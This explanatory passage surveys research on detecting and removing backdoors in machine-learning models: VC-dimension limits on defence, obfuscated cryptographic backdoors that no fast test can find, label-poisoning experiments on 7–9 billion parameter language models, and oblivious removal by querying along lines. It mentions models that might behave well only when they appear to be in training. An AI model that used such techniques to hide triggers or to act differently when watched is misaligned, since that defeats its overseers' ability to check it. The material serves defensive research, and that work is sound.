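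For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The best achievable probability of winning is

$$
\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big),
$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Defence therefore works if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

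The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from a small sample. The defender collects about $m = 1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs with the received function's answers, and uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees a win with probability of about $1 - 3d/m$, or 99.85%. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each sample has only 20 inputs, which is too few for the proof to guarantee anything.

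This result assumes a random trigger, which makes it hard to apply to ordinary backdoors. Someone who puts a yellow square on a stop sign has chosen the square, so a picture with the square is not a random draw from ordinary traffic scenes. Large networks also have such a high VC dimension that $\varepsilon$ would have to be tiny. Christiano and colleagues were interested in models that might behave well only when they appear to be in training, but they acknowledge that nothing makes the trigger random in that case either.

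The result changes when the defender has limited computing power. If a fast algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, a fast defence exists. But for the class of all reasonably small circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker uses a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and flips the answer on the trigger. The attacker then obfuscates the program, rewriting it so that its code doesn't reveal the exception. A defender with unlimited time would still win, because $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$.

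A defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each series of answers leads to a different leaf. If a leaf is 20 questions deep, only about one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches it. A backdoor that changes the output for very few inputs must therefore sit deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one. Random inputs seldom go that deep in a tree of limited size. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, at most about one in a thousand needs 20 questions or more. The defender can therefore count the questions the tree asks about an input and raise the alarm if there are too many.

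### Hidden rules and poisoned labels

Later work has extended the cryptographic attacks to networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes backdoors that no efficient test can detect in standard networks, even with access to all the weights, provided that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that no test can detect backdoors up to a certain strength in networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights.

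These attackers control more than the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned data cannot hide the trigger rule in this way. Training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises them too. If the rule is too hard to learn from labelled examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning the data.

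Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and accuracy stayed at about 50% for both the attacker's and the defender's models.

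This doesn't contradict Pichler and colleagues, because Kaneko's defender has examples of triggered inputs and wants to reconstruct the rule, not decide whether a backdoor exists. A defender who doesn't know the trigger usually lacks such examples. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by trigger inversion for backdoors that require several strings together. This worked for up to eight strings, though it usually took more data than when the defender had correct labels from the start. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

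### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that no test can find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this by assuming something about the correct answers instead of the trigger. In their simplest case, they assume the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input.

Suppose the correct answer is $2x+1$, and an attacker has made the model return 100 at $x = 5$. The defender queries the model at 1 and 3 instead of 5, and gets 3 and 7. The line through these two points gives 11 at $x = 5$, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the results, in case some of the model's other answers are also wrong.

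When inputs have more dimensions, the defender picks random pairs of points on a line through the suspicious input. Goldwasser and colleagues choose them so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs. A model that is correct on most inputs is then probably correct on both points, whichever input the attacker has targeted. The number of queries does not grow with the number of dimensions, but small errors in the model's outputs grow roughly in proportion to it.

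This defence needs no information about the trigger's size, shape or application rule. It requires a model that is accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with labelled examples, and inputs spread uniformly over a known region. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Image classification does not closely match any of these settings. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. They also state that secure removal cannot work for every data distribution, so the defender must still make assumptions about the task, even without any about the trigger.
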